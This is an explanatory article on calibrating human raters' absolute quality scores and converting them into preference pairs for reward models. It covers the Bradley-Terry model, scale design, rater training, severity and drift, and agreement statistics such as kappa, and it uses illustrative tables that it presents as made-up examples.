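# Calibrating absolute quality scores across human raters and converting them into preference pairs for reward models

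## Absolute scores, preference pairs and what a reward model needs

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to judge what their models write. Often they ask for an absolute score, where the rater reads one response and rates it on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 8, without ranking it against another response. Raters use such scales differently, so one rater's 6 can be another's 4. Most reward models, the models that score responses during training, learn from preference pairs rather than single scores. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. Training a reward model on pairs made from absolute scores therefore involves calibration, which puts different raters' scores on a common scale, and conversion, which turns the scores into pairs.

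### What a reward model is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a model on people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

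In that last step the reward model stands in for the raters, because there are far too many responses for people to read. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The team hired 40 contractors and trained the reward model on their rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. If the reward model's scores track something other than quality, the language model will learn to produce that instead.

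Most reward models are language models with a small final layer added. As Lambert explains, this layer turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the reward, written r below. The reward has a different origin from a rater's score and, as the formula further down shows, different units, though the two look alike and are easy to confuse.

### Scores, comparisons and ordinal numbers

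Reward models can use absolute scores from human raters or comparisons, in which the rater sees several responses to one prompt and picks one or orders them. Lambert calls these ratings and rankings, and reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as metadata. Many projects collect both. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers give each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and also rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) documents a public dataset whose annotators first scored each response on 5-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then chose between two responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) note in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Google's dialogue model LaMDA used absolute ratings rather than comparisons.

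Raters usually give absolute scores on a Likert-type scale, where they pick one of 5, 7 or 8 ordered categories. The scale is named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, who in 1932 asked people to respond to statements on a scale from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve". His scale was the sum of a person's answers to many such items. Machine learning researchers use "Likert" for a single item and also for comparisons, an ambiguity that matters later in this section.

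The numbers on such a scale are ordinal. A response rated 7 ranks above one rated 6, but the step from 6 to 7 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. The scale's designer could have given the categories any other increasing numbers, and the raters would have been making the same choices.

Averaging ordinal scores requires an assumption about the spacing between categories that the scores themselves cannot confirm. Suppose two raters give response X a 4 and an 8, and give response Y a 7 and a 6. X averages 6 and Y averages 6.5, so Y wins. If we renumber only the top category, from 8 to 10, X averages 7 and beats Y, although neither rater has changed any judgment. The ranking flips here because the two averages are close, and statisticians have long disagreed about how often real data cause this kind of problem. Some have found that analyses hold up even when the spacing is fairly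 heavily distorted.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The most common type of reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. In its original form each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Strengths must stay above zero, which is awkward for a model that can output any number. So researchers write each strength as p = e^r, where r can be anything. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives the form that reward models use:

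P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With equal rewards, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 4 to 98%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Adding a constant c to both rewards leaves r(A) − r(B) unchanged. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 predict that A wins 73% of the time, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Doubling the rewards from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 also doubles the difference, which raises the prediction to 88%.

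In preference data, each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so one can shift the rewards by a different constant for each prompt without changing any predicted preference. For example, one could add 5 to the rewards of all responses to one prompt and subtract 3 from those for another. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the best answer to a hard question deserves a higher reward than the worst answer to an easy one.

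Practitioners correct for this by hand. Bai and colleagues warn that scores from different reward models are not directly comparable, since the absolute value "has no meaning". Before comparing models, they subtracted each model's average score on a held-out set of several thousand samples from its scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero. Both adjustments are conventions, and neither changes which of two responses scores higher.

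The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough to predict every comparison. Bai and colleagues give an example where this may not hold. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A must lead C by 4, which gives A a predicted 98% chance of winning. They would expect the true gap to be smaller. Still, the formula predicted well within the range they tested. They grouped pairs by reward gap and checked how often workers had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the results were very close to the predicted curve. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the higher-scoring response won slightly more often than predicted.

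Relative data are therefore enough for training, because the formula takes two responses and predicts a winner. It has no input for an absolute score. A rater's scores can't be used directly as rewards, because they are not in the formula's units. Scores of 7 and 5 would give the first response an 88% chance of winning, while the same opinion expressed as 70 and 50 on a 100-point scale would make its win nearly certain. The order of the scores is the same on both scales, and a converted preference (a preference pair derived from absolute scores) keeps at least that order. Developers can also train a reward model to predict the scores themselves, with a different training loss, but a Bradley-Terry model needs them converted into pairs first.

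### An 8-point scale that is not an absolute scale

Readers looking for a precedent for 8-point scoring tend to find the work of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which used a comparative scale. Workers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and marked a position on the scale between them. In the layout, which Lambert reproduces, 1 means a strong preference for A, 8 means a strong preference for B, and the positions between them mean weaker preferences. Workers could not declare a tie because a scale with an even number of positions has no middle.

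A 7 on an absolute 8-point scale is therefore a high mark for one response, while a 7 on the comparative scale is a fairly strong preference for B over A, and B may still be poor. Swapping the two responses on the screen would turn a comparative 7 into a 2, but an absolute 7 should stay a 7 wherever the response appears.

Absolute and comparative ratings also tend to have different biases. A rater's habit of scoring everything low doesn't show up in comparative ratings, but the rater can still favor one side of the screen. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a bias towards the second response, strongest among "slightly better" judgments. Its earlier absolute scores had a similar tilt, with the second response scoring higher on helpfulness in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Raters who score two responses in one sitting may well be comparing them, even when the question asks for absolute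 scores.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic then dropped every comparison at the weakest preference strength and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted, so a slight preference that remained in the dataset counted as much as an overwhelming one. Their instructions had told workers to press a button near the middle when two replies were equally helpful or equally unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. Workers therefore used the same buttons for pairs of good replies and pairs of bad ones, and dropping the weakest preferences removed pairs of both kinds.

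*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether preference strengths like the discarded ones carry useful information. It used HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series as HelpSteer2, whose annotators mark preferences from −3 to 3. The researchers withheld one annotator's judgment and checked whether stronger preferences from the others predicted agreement with it. The result gives some support for treating strength as informative, but it does not establish that the steps are equal. Comparative strengths are ordinal, just as absolute scores are, so a 3 is not three times a 1. Withholding a judgment was essential because, when the researchers reused the annotations that had produced the combined label, agreement was 100% for every strength except a tie, which shows only that the label matched the annotations used to produce it.

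### Why collect absolute scores at all

The usual reason for collecting scores when training needs comparisons is that scoring can take fewer judgments. Scoring n responses to a prompt takes n judgments, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. For four responses that is 4 judgments against 6, and for nine it is 9 against 36. Scores also make it easier to add to a dataset later, because a tenth response needs only one new score to be compared with the other nine.

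Scoring takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair only when a prompt has more than three responses. With three, the counts are equal, and with two, as in many preference datasets, one comparison takes the place of two scores. Ranking removes much of the advantage scoring has with larger sets, because a labeler who puts nine responses in order supplies all 36 pairs in one pass. These counts also leave out reliability. If raters give comparisons more consistently than scores, scoring may be the worse choice even when it takes fewer judgments.

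I think the main reason to collect absolute scores, for most projects, is that they show whether a response is any good.

Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a pair is often incorrect and only better than the alternative. Two wrong answers can make a valid pair. Scores of 2 and 1 yield the same preference as scores of 8 and 7, so conversion discards how good the responses were. Before conversion, a team can use the absolute scores, for instance to find prompts on which every response failed or to pick responses good enough to use as examples for imitation.

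Both uses depend on a 7 from one rater meaning roughly the same as a 7 from another. The made-up scores below show how that can fail. Three raters scored the same six responses, two for each of prompts A, B and C, on an absolute scale from 1 to 8.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| A2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| C1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
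| C2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The columns look very different because Rater 1 never scores below 6 and Rater 2 never scores above 6. But the raters mostly agree on the order of the responses. All three put A1 above A2 and B1 above B2, and all three give B1 their highest score. They disagree only on prompt C, where Rater 1 has a tie, Rater 2 prefers C2 and Rater 3 prefers C1.

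## Designing the scale and preparing the raters

Rater 1 in the table above used only three of the eight points. Computation can later correct for that rater's high average, but it can't recover a difference the rater never recorded, such as which of C1 and C2 was better. Teams therefore need to settle the scale, the instructions and the division of work before anyone scores a response.

### The number of points

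A scale with more points lets raters record smaller differences. If a rater spread scores evenly and at random over the scale, two responses would tie 20% of the time on a 5-point scale and 12.5% of the time on an 8-point one. Ties are probably more common in practice, since responses to the same prompt often resemble each other. But extra points only help while raters can explain how a 6 differs from a 7, because when they can't, they break ties by guessing.

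Scores for strong models can also cluster near the top of a scale. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored coherence from 0 to 4, and the average was 3.64. Most responses were coherent, so the score could do little to distinguish them. A team can catch this early by trying the scale on responses from the models it plans to train.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) compared three scales by having 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, with tasks ranging from judging how similar two sentences are to rating a chatbot's answers to open-ended questions. Every student scored every item on all three scales, with about a week or more between scales and the items in a new order each time.

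The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when raters give identical scores and falls if one rater is consistently harsher.

| Scale | Student panel | Model panel | Student average against model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale brings models' scores closest to people's. For a team collecting human scores, the student column matters more, and it differs little between scales. Its figures are for scores averaged over 12 people, and few projects can afford that many raters for each response. From these figures, the standard formula gives a reliability for one student's score of about 0.65 on the 0–5 scale, 0.57 on 0–10 and 0.63 on 0–100.

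A few individuals may account for the weak result on the 0–10 scale. Agreement among the six women was almost the same on 0–5 and 0–10 (0.933 and 0.932), while among the six men it fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The tables give no error margins. The ranking of the scales also changed with the task. On the open-ended chatbot questions, which are closest to what reward model teams score, students and models agreed most closely on the 0–10 scale.

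The experiment's main limitation for anyone choosing between 5 and 8 points is that raters could enter fractions on all three scales. A student who wanted a score between 3 and 4 could write 3.5, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers and not how many categories raters had. The results therefore give no reason to reject an 8-point scale. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people rated language output more consistently on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse ones. All their own raters were graduate students, who may use a scale differently from a paid workforce.

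### When raters use only the ends

A pilot can show how many points on a scale raters actually use. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) studied the questions that human reviewers and language models ask about research papers. They first scored each question from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding (whether it engages with the paper's content). After a quarter of the annotation, they found that over 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5, and switched to scoring each dimension 0 or 1. The researchers did the annotation themselves, so careless crowd work is unlikely to explain why the ratings clustered at the extremes.

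Raters may have favored the ends of the 5-point scale because the questions were either very good or very bad. In the later 0-or-1 scoring, questions from one model averaged 0.05 out of a possible 3, against 1.57 for those from human reviewers. The dimensions may also have suited a yes or no better than a 5-point scale, since it is hard to say what a 3 would mean when judging whether a question points to specific content in the paper. Raters may also have lacked a clear idea of what a 2 or a 4 meant, and so chose the ends instead.

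Each cause needs a different fix, so a designer who sees this pattern should first look at each rater's scores separately. If only some raters use just the ends of the scale, the problem is how they use it, and more practice or a later correction may help. If all the raters do, the designer can ask them why they didn't give a 3 to some middling responses. Their answers should show whether the middle points need better descriptions or the dimension has only two levels.

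A two-point scale worked for Sharma and colleagues, who trained their reward model to predict the labels themselves, but it is a poor source of preference pairs because it produces many ties. If half of all responses get a 1, two responses picked at random tie half the time. Adding together scores from three dimensions cuts this to about 31% if the dimensions are independent, but they usually aren't, since good responses tend to do well on all of them. A team that needs pairs should try rewriting the descriptions of the scale's middle points before removing them.

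### Midpoints and wording

An absolute scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so on an 8-point scale raters must place every response in the lower half (1 to 4) or the upper half (5 to 8). Two responses can still tie, as C1 and C2 did when Rater 1 gave both a 6, because an even number of points rules out ties only on a comparative scale.

A midpoint gives raters a score for middling responses, which they would otherwise split more or less at random between the two middle points of an even scale. But hurried or unsure raters also choose the midpoint, so a 3 out of 5 can mean either "mediocre" or "no idea". On any scale, a separate "can't judge" button prevents this ambiguity. An even scale is useful if the team wants a cut-off, such as between responses a user could and couldn't rely on, because the cut-off then falls between two points rather than on one.

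The wording of the scale points probably matters more than whether there is a midpoint. For the chatbot questions, Li and colleagues labelled five bands of the 0–5 scale from "Poor" through "Average" to "Excellent". Such labels are quick to write, but they leave plenty of room for differences in severity because each rater has to decide what counts as average. Labels that describe something the rater can check leave less room for these differences.

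*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, gives criteria for every level of a 0–4 scale. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5-point scale to rate the comments surgeons make to trainees during operations, and describes only points 1, 3 and 5. That is reasonable on a 5-point scale because each undescribed point sits between two described ones. On an 8-point scale with only the ends described, raters would have to decide for themselves what the six points in between mean.

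The following made-up example words every point of an 8-point scale for a general-purpose assistant.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful, or has nothing to do with the request |
| 2 | On topic, but the main answer is wrong |
| 3 | Partly right, but the user would have to redo most of it |
| 4 | Mostly right, with an error or gap that could mislead the user |
| 5 | Safe to use, but leaves out something the user asked for |
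| 6 | Correct and complete, but padded or hard to follow |
| 7 | Correct, complete and clear |
| 8 | As for 7, and an expert would change nothing |

The cut-off here falls between 4 and 5. The wording also gives correctness priority over style, so a well-written response with a misleading error can't score above 4. Without such a rule, some raters will forgive an error in a polished response and others won't.

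### One score or several

Many projects collect several scores per response. HelpSteer's raters gave five, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate scores help show why a response did badly, and the team can change how much each one counts without collecting new data.

Scoring several attributes separately also takes more work, and some of the scores add little. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so the two scores carried nearly the same information. Part of that correlation may come from the same person giving both scores and letting the first influence the second. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so it measured something different. Wang and colleagues argue that training a reward model to predict verbosity makes it less likely to rate responses as better just because they are longer.

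Each preference pair needs a single winner, so the team has to combine the scores from different dimensions, and the weights it chooses will decide which response wins in some pairs. Suppose one response gets 4 for correctness and 2 for clarity, and another gets 3 for correctness and 4 for clarity. The second wins if both dimensions count equally, but the first wins if correctness counts three times as much.

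Raters who give a single overall score have to weigh several criteria against each other, and the instructions can explain how. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 after reading a list of factors in order of importance, with fluency first, relevance second and substance third. A reward model team would want a different order, because a fluent wrong answer could score well under this one, but the method requires only one score per response. For a team whose main product is preference pairs, one overall score with ranked criteria is a sensible default. Scores on further dimensions are worth collecting if the team already knows how it will use them.

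### One response on screen or several

HelpSteer's raters scored each response independently, while HelpSteer2's raters scored two responses to the same prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues report that this gave better-calibrated scores in their early analysis, because a rater who has just seen a much worse response will leave a suitable gap between the two scores. They published no figures for the effect. They also cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to reduce the mental load on raters. The annotators in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* saw six responses to each instruction but scored each one individually.

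Seeing the responses together should help raters order them consistently, which the pairs depend on. But the scores then start to depend on which other responses are shown. A mediocre answer next to three terrible ones may get a 7, so the score no longer shows whether the answer is good.

A compromise is to have one rater score all the responses to a prompt in a row, one per screen, with the description of each point on the scale always visible. The order of the responses should be random for each rater. If one model's response always comes first, any effect of position will look like a difference in quality between models.

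### Preparing the raters

Preparation starts with written criteria, and much of their value comes from settling awkward cases. The HelpSteer2 team and its data vendor, for example, had to clarify whether coherence takes earlier turns of a conversation into account, and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. It also helps to find out beforehand how raters understand the quality they will score. *Are Akpans Trick or Treat* (2022), a study of helpfulness in dialogue systems, asked workers for their own criteria of helpfulness before sharing the official definition.

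Some indirect evidence suggests that raters take in written guidance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used a language model to classify the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Of these reasons, 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned matters such as agreement with the user. The paper interprets this as a sign that its guidance worked. But annotators who know the guidelines also know which reasons sound acceptable, and they may not notice how much style sways them.

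Raters then need scored examples, ideally at least two for each point on the scale, each with a sentence explaining its score. Raters learn more from two examples of a 6 that fail in different ways than from two similar ones. The examples should include responses that are better than they look, such as a short, plain and fully correct answer.

In the practice round, everyone scores the same responses alone and then compares results. Kocielnik and colleagues did this with 30 practice items and two raters who knew surgery. The raters discussed any scores that differed by two or more points until they agreed on how to interpret the criteria. They then scored 30 new items, which the researchers had chosen to cover low, middle and high scores on each criterion.

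Testing raters on new items is essential because they will agree about the cases they have already discussed. On the new items, agreement was between 0.67 and 0.79 for five of the six criteria, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For timeliness it was 0.44. The raters were reading single transcribed remarks without the video or the surrounding conversation, so they could hardly tell whether a remark had come at the right moment. More training wouldn't have fixed that, because a criterion has to be something raters can judge from what is on their screen.

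The last step is a qualification test. HelpSteer's raters took a training course that ended with 35 sample responses to annotate. *Are Akpans Trick or Treat* gave crowd workers 24 worked examples and then 30 multiple-choice questions about 10 dialogues, with a pass mark of 24. The final pool had 44 workers, all with long and nearly spotless records on the crowdsourcing platform.

On an 8-point scale, requiring raters to match the agreed scores exactly is too strict. A team could require most of a rater's scores to fall within one point of the agreed score, and separately require the rater to score clearly better responses higher than clearly worse ones. The second requirement matters more for preference pairs. A rater who orders every response correctly but scores two points too low is still useful, because later calibration can correct for severity.

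Even after this preparation, the first real scores may be poor. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers can expect to throw out a larger share of those batches than of later ones.

### Does training narrow the differences?

There is little controlled evidence on how the full training affects scores compared with the written instructions alone. A proper test would randomly assign raters to one or the other, then have both groups score the same new responses. None of the projects described here did that.

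HelpSteer2 reports that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after a series of improvements, only one of which was clearer guidance. The vendor also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and the project used up to five raters per response and kept only the three who agreed most. That last step raises agreement even if raters score no more consistently than before. For example, five raters who give 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 differ by up to three points, while the closest three differ by at most one.

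The surgical study had no untrained group, and with 30 test items its estimates were rough. The 95% confidence interval for "encouragement", the criterion with the highest agreement, ran from 0.46 to 0.91. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) expected people to score by different standards, so they gave three postgraduate raters standard criteria and the same training. The study didn't measure whether this helped.

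Training is still worth doing, since raters who have never discussed what a 6 means have no particular reason to agree on it. But training may not remove all the differences between raters, so a team should plan to measure those that remain.

### Checks during the work

Raters' scoring can change after they qualify, so some items should be checks that look like ordinary work. One such check is to repeat a response the rater has already scored, which shows how consistent that rater is. The gap should be long enough for the rater to forget the first score. Li and colleagues left a week or more between scales, which is a reasonable guide.

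A known item is a response with a score that experienced raters have already agreed on. Known items can reveal consistent bias, which repeats miss because a rater who is always two points too harsh will pass every repeat. They also show drift if the team spreads them over the whole project. Some should come from the middle of the scale, where raters are most likely to disagree, and the agreed score should allow a range if the experts were split.

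Liu and colleagues had raters review all their own scores at the end, which let the raters adjust early scores to match the standard they settled on later. A team that does this should save the original scores, because the revisions would otherwise erase the evidence of drift.

Raters who contradict themselves on repeated items, or score bad responses above good ones, need retraining or removal. Harshness alone is a weak reason to drop a rater. Rater 2 in the running example is harsh but mostly agrees with the others on how the responses rank.

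### Who scores what

The assignment of work limits what any later calibration can do, and three rules cover most of it.

The same rater should score all the responses to a prompt. Suppose that in the running example only Rater 2 had scored A1, giving it a 4, and only Rater 1 had scored A2, giving it a 6. A2 would then have the higher score, although all three raters put A1 first. When the same rater scores both responses, that rater's severity affects both scores and doesn't change their order.

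The team should also assign prompts at random. If raters choose their own work, some will take the short or easy prompts, and a high average could then mean either a lenient rater or an easy batch. Expertise is a fair reason for an exception. Sharma and colleagues let annotators skip papers far outside their field and reassigned them, while the HelpSteer2 team filtered out prompts containing code because its raters weren't programmers. If a team needs specialists, it can assign prompts at random within each specialty.

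Finally, shared items should link all the raters, directly or through other raters, so that a later calculation can separate the raters' severity from the items' quality. If raters 1 to 6 share items only among themselves, and so do raters 7 to 12, the two groups have no common reference. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, and it was rare for several of them to score the same set of samples. Each response had at least three scores, but there was little data for comparing any two particular raters.

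One plan for 12 raters and 600 prompts, with four responses per prompt, is to have two raters score each prompt and to rotate the pairs. Twelve raters can form 66 pairs. Each pair gets nine randomly chosen prompts, which uses 594 of them. The remaining six prompts go to six pairs that have no rater in common. Every rater then scores exactly 100 prompts and shares at least nine of them, or 36 responses, with each of the other 11 raters.

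| Part of the plan | Scores per rater | Scores in total |
|---|---|---|
| Main work: 100 prompts per rater, four responses each | 400 | 4,800 |
| Known items: five extra prompts that everyone scores | 20 | 240 |
| Hidden repeats: five of the rater's earlier prompts | 20 | 240 |
| Practice round | 30 | 360 |
| Qualification test | 30 | 360 |
| Total | 500 | 6,000 |

Candidates who fail the test add to the total. The 20 known items are enough for a rough check. If a rater's scores typically differ from the agreed ones by about a point in either direction, the average difference over 20 items will be accurate to within roughly half a point. That is enough to detect a rater who is a full point too harsh, but not a small drift from one week to the next.

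Giving each prompt to a single rater would cut the main work to 2,400 scores, but only the known items would link the raters. A middle option is to have all 12 raters score the same 24 prompts and give each of the other 576 to one rater, for 3,456 scores in the main work. This links the raters well, but the links rest on just 24 prompts, and most responses get no second score. A second score is worth paying for if the budget allows. If one rater's score has a reliability of 0.65, as on the 0–5 scale in Li and colleagues' study, the average of two has a reliability of about 0.79. Having all 12 raters score everything would take 28,800 scores.

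## Measuring how raters differ

A team can compare its raters using shared prompts, known items and hidden repeats. When two raters score the same response differently, the team should find out why before correcting any scores. Arithmetic can correct a harsh rater's scores but not a careless rater's, and scores that reflect a different but reasonable view of quality may not need correcting.

The table below summarizes the running example. The standard deviation measures how far a rater's scores typically lie from that rater's own mean. The standard deviations here are calculated with a divisor of six, the number of responses.

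| Rater | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 0.75 | 6 and 8 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 1.57 | 1 and 6 |
| 3 | 4.83 | 1.34 | 3 and 7 |

### Severity and range use

Rater 2 scored every response lower than Rater 1 did, by 3.5 points on average. Severity appears as a gap like this between two raters' averages on the same responses. Calibration can remove it by adding a constant to all of one rater's scores, which leaves their order unchanged.

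*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) shows how much differences in severity alone can reduce agreement. A new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Even if the newcomer had flagged every item the others flagged, agreement could have reached at most 63% with one and 58% with the other. The paper's chance-corrected figures imply that actual agreement was about 55%, so the newcomer also differed somewhat about which items were stigmatizing. Calibration can do little with yes-or-no labels like these, because a "yes" doesn't record how close the item was to being a "no".

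Differences in how much of the scale raters use show up as differences in the standard deviations of their scores. Rater 1 put A1 one point above A2, and Rater 2 put it three points above. If a team averages raw scores, Rater 2's opinion about that pair counts three times as much as Rater 1's, though nothing suggests that Rater 2 felt more strongly. Calibration can stretch or shrink a rater's scores to correct this, provided the raters saw similar mixes of responses, because a rater who saw only mediocre responses would also have a small standard deviation.

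Even experts who are given reference examples differ in how high they score and how often they use the ends of the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting score 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each specialist first looked at reference paintings that illustrated the levels of the scale, and could reopen them at any time. The specialists' mean scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each specialist's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

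Some of that spread may come from the paintings. The specialists worked in three panels of five, each with its own genre and its own 50 paintings, so one panel may have had better or more varied work. But the paintings would have to be very unusual to explain a gap between 10% and 81%.

### Crowding at the middle or the ends

The specialist who gave 81% extreme scores was using a 5-point scale almost like a 2-point one. Other raters cluster their scores around the middle, often because a 4 on an 8-point scale feels safer than a 2. Averages can hide both habits, because a rater who gives equal numbers of 1s and 5s has the same mean as one who gives only 3s. A team should therefore plot how often each rater uses each score. As in a pilot, comparing the plots shows whether all raters cluster their scores or only some.

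Calibration maps identical scores from one rater to the same new value, so it can't break ties. Ranking the three items that Rater 1 scored 6 requires either another rater's scores or asking Rater 1 again.

### Drift

Drift appears as a trend in one rater's scores over time. Suppose a rater scores items 0.2 points above their agreed scores in the first week and 0.8 points below in the sixth. The rater has become one point harsher, although the average over the whole project might look only slightly low.

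There are usually too few known items to show this week by week, but the ordinary scores can help if the team assigned prompts at random. In the 12-rater plan, a rater who spreads 400 scores over six weeks gives about 67 a week. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two weekly averages is accurate to roughly half a point at best, so the team could detect a full-point shift but not a quarter-point one. The team should compare each rater with the rest of the group in the same week, because if everyone's scores fall together, the responses may have got worse.

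Calibration can remove drift by correcting each period separately, though this leaves less data for each correction. Drift does little harm to preference pairs if a rater scores all the responses to a prompt in one sitting, because the rater's standard hardly has time to change between them.

Rescoring old items is another way to look for drift, but the choice of items matters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for how subjective they were and later rescored a subset. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores. The two may have moved towards a shared standard, but the researchers had picked many of those texts because the annotators' first scores were far apart. Some of those gaps were probably due to chance and unlikely to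 recur, so agreement would have improved somewhat even if neither annotator had changed standards.

### Inconsistency and real disagreement

A rater is inconsistent if they give the same response a 7 one day and a 4 another, with no trend behind the change. Measuring this directly requires having the rater score the same responses more than once. Calibration can't remove the inconsistency, because a fixed correction can't cancel errors that vary randomly, but averaging several scores reduces it.

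Real disagreement means raters hold stable but different views about what is good. On prompt C, Rater 2 preferred C2 and Rater 3 preferred C1. One of them may have made a mistake, or Rater 2 may like something about C2 that Rater 3 doesn't, such as its brevity. We can't tell which from a single pair. If Rater 2 prefers the shorter response across many prompts, and does so again when rating the same prompts a second time, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference in preference.

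Adjusting for severity or range use won't make these two raters agree on prompt C, and a team shouldn't want it to. If users would split the same way, choosing a single winner would misrepresent their preferences. The team can keep both judgments, or decide that its assistant should be brief and write that into the instructions.

A low agreement figure isn't enough to tell real differences of opinion from random answers. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked participants to set a slider to their own personal threshold for a decision. Agreement was about as low as chance would produce (−0.079 on one measure and 0.063 on another). The researchers had expected people to differ, since there was no correct setting, but people who moved the slider without thinking would have produced similar figures.

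*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists ambiguity, impossibility and the annotator's identity as causes of annotation problems, in addition to error and subjectivity. The paper draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. An example of an impossible task is judging the timing of a surgeon's remark from a transcript alone. These causes can look the same in the scores but need different remedies. For example, more careful raters won't help if the instructions are ambiguous.

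### What the agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually report agreement as a single statistic, and the choice of statistic matters a lot. The values below come from the running example, whose six responses are far too few for a real estimate but enough to show how the statistics behave.

| Statistic | Raters | Value | Does severity lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 1 and 2 | 0% | Yes |
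| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 1 and 2 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | All three | 0.29 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | All three | 0.12 | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | All three | 0.73 | No |
| Kendall's W | All three | 0.87 | No |

**Exact agreement** is the share of responses to which raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it counts a one-point difference the same as a seven-point one. It also includes agreement by chance, which is more likely on a scale with fewer points, so percentages from scales of different lengths aren't comparable.

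**Cohen's kappa** corrects for luck. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score, then:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026) had three raters judge how relevant engineering documents were, on a scale from 0 to 2. Raters 2 and 3 agreed on 77.2% of items and raters 1 and 3 on 76.7%, but their kappas were 0.36 and 0.51, respectively. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement for raters 2 and 3 but only 52% for raters 1 and 3.

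**Quadratic-weighted kappa** also takes the size of each difference into account, by squaring it:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other, regardless of which responses they belong to. For Raters 1 and 2 in the running example, the observed figure is 13.17 and the chance figure is 15.28, so weighted kappa is 0.14. Squaring makes a three-point difference count nine times as much as a one-point difference, which assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The main drawback for calibration is that severity and carelessness both lower kappa. The ordinary correlation between Raters 1 and 2 is 0.90, even though a kappa of 0.14 suggests that they score almost at random.

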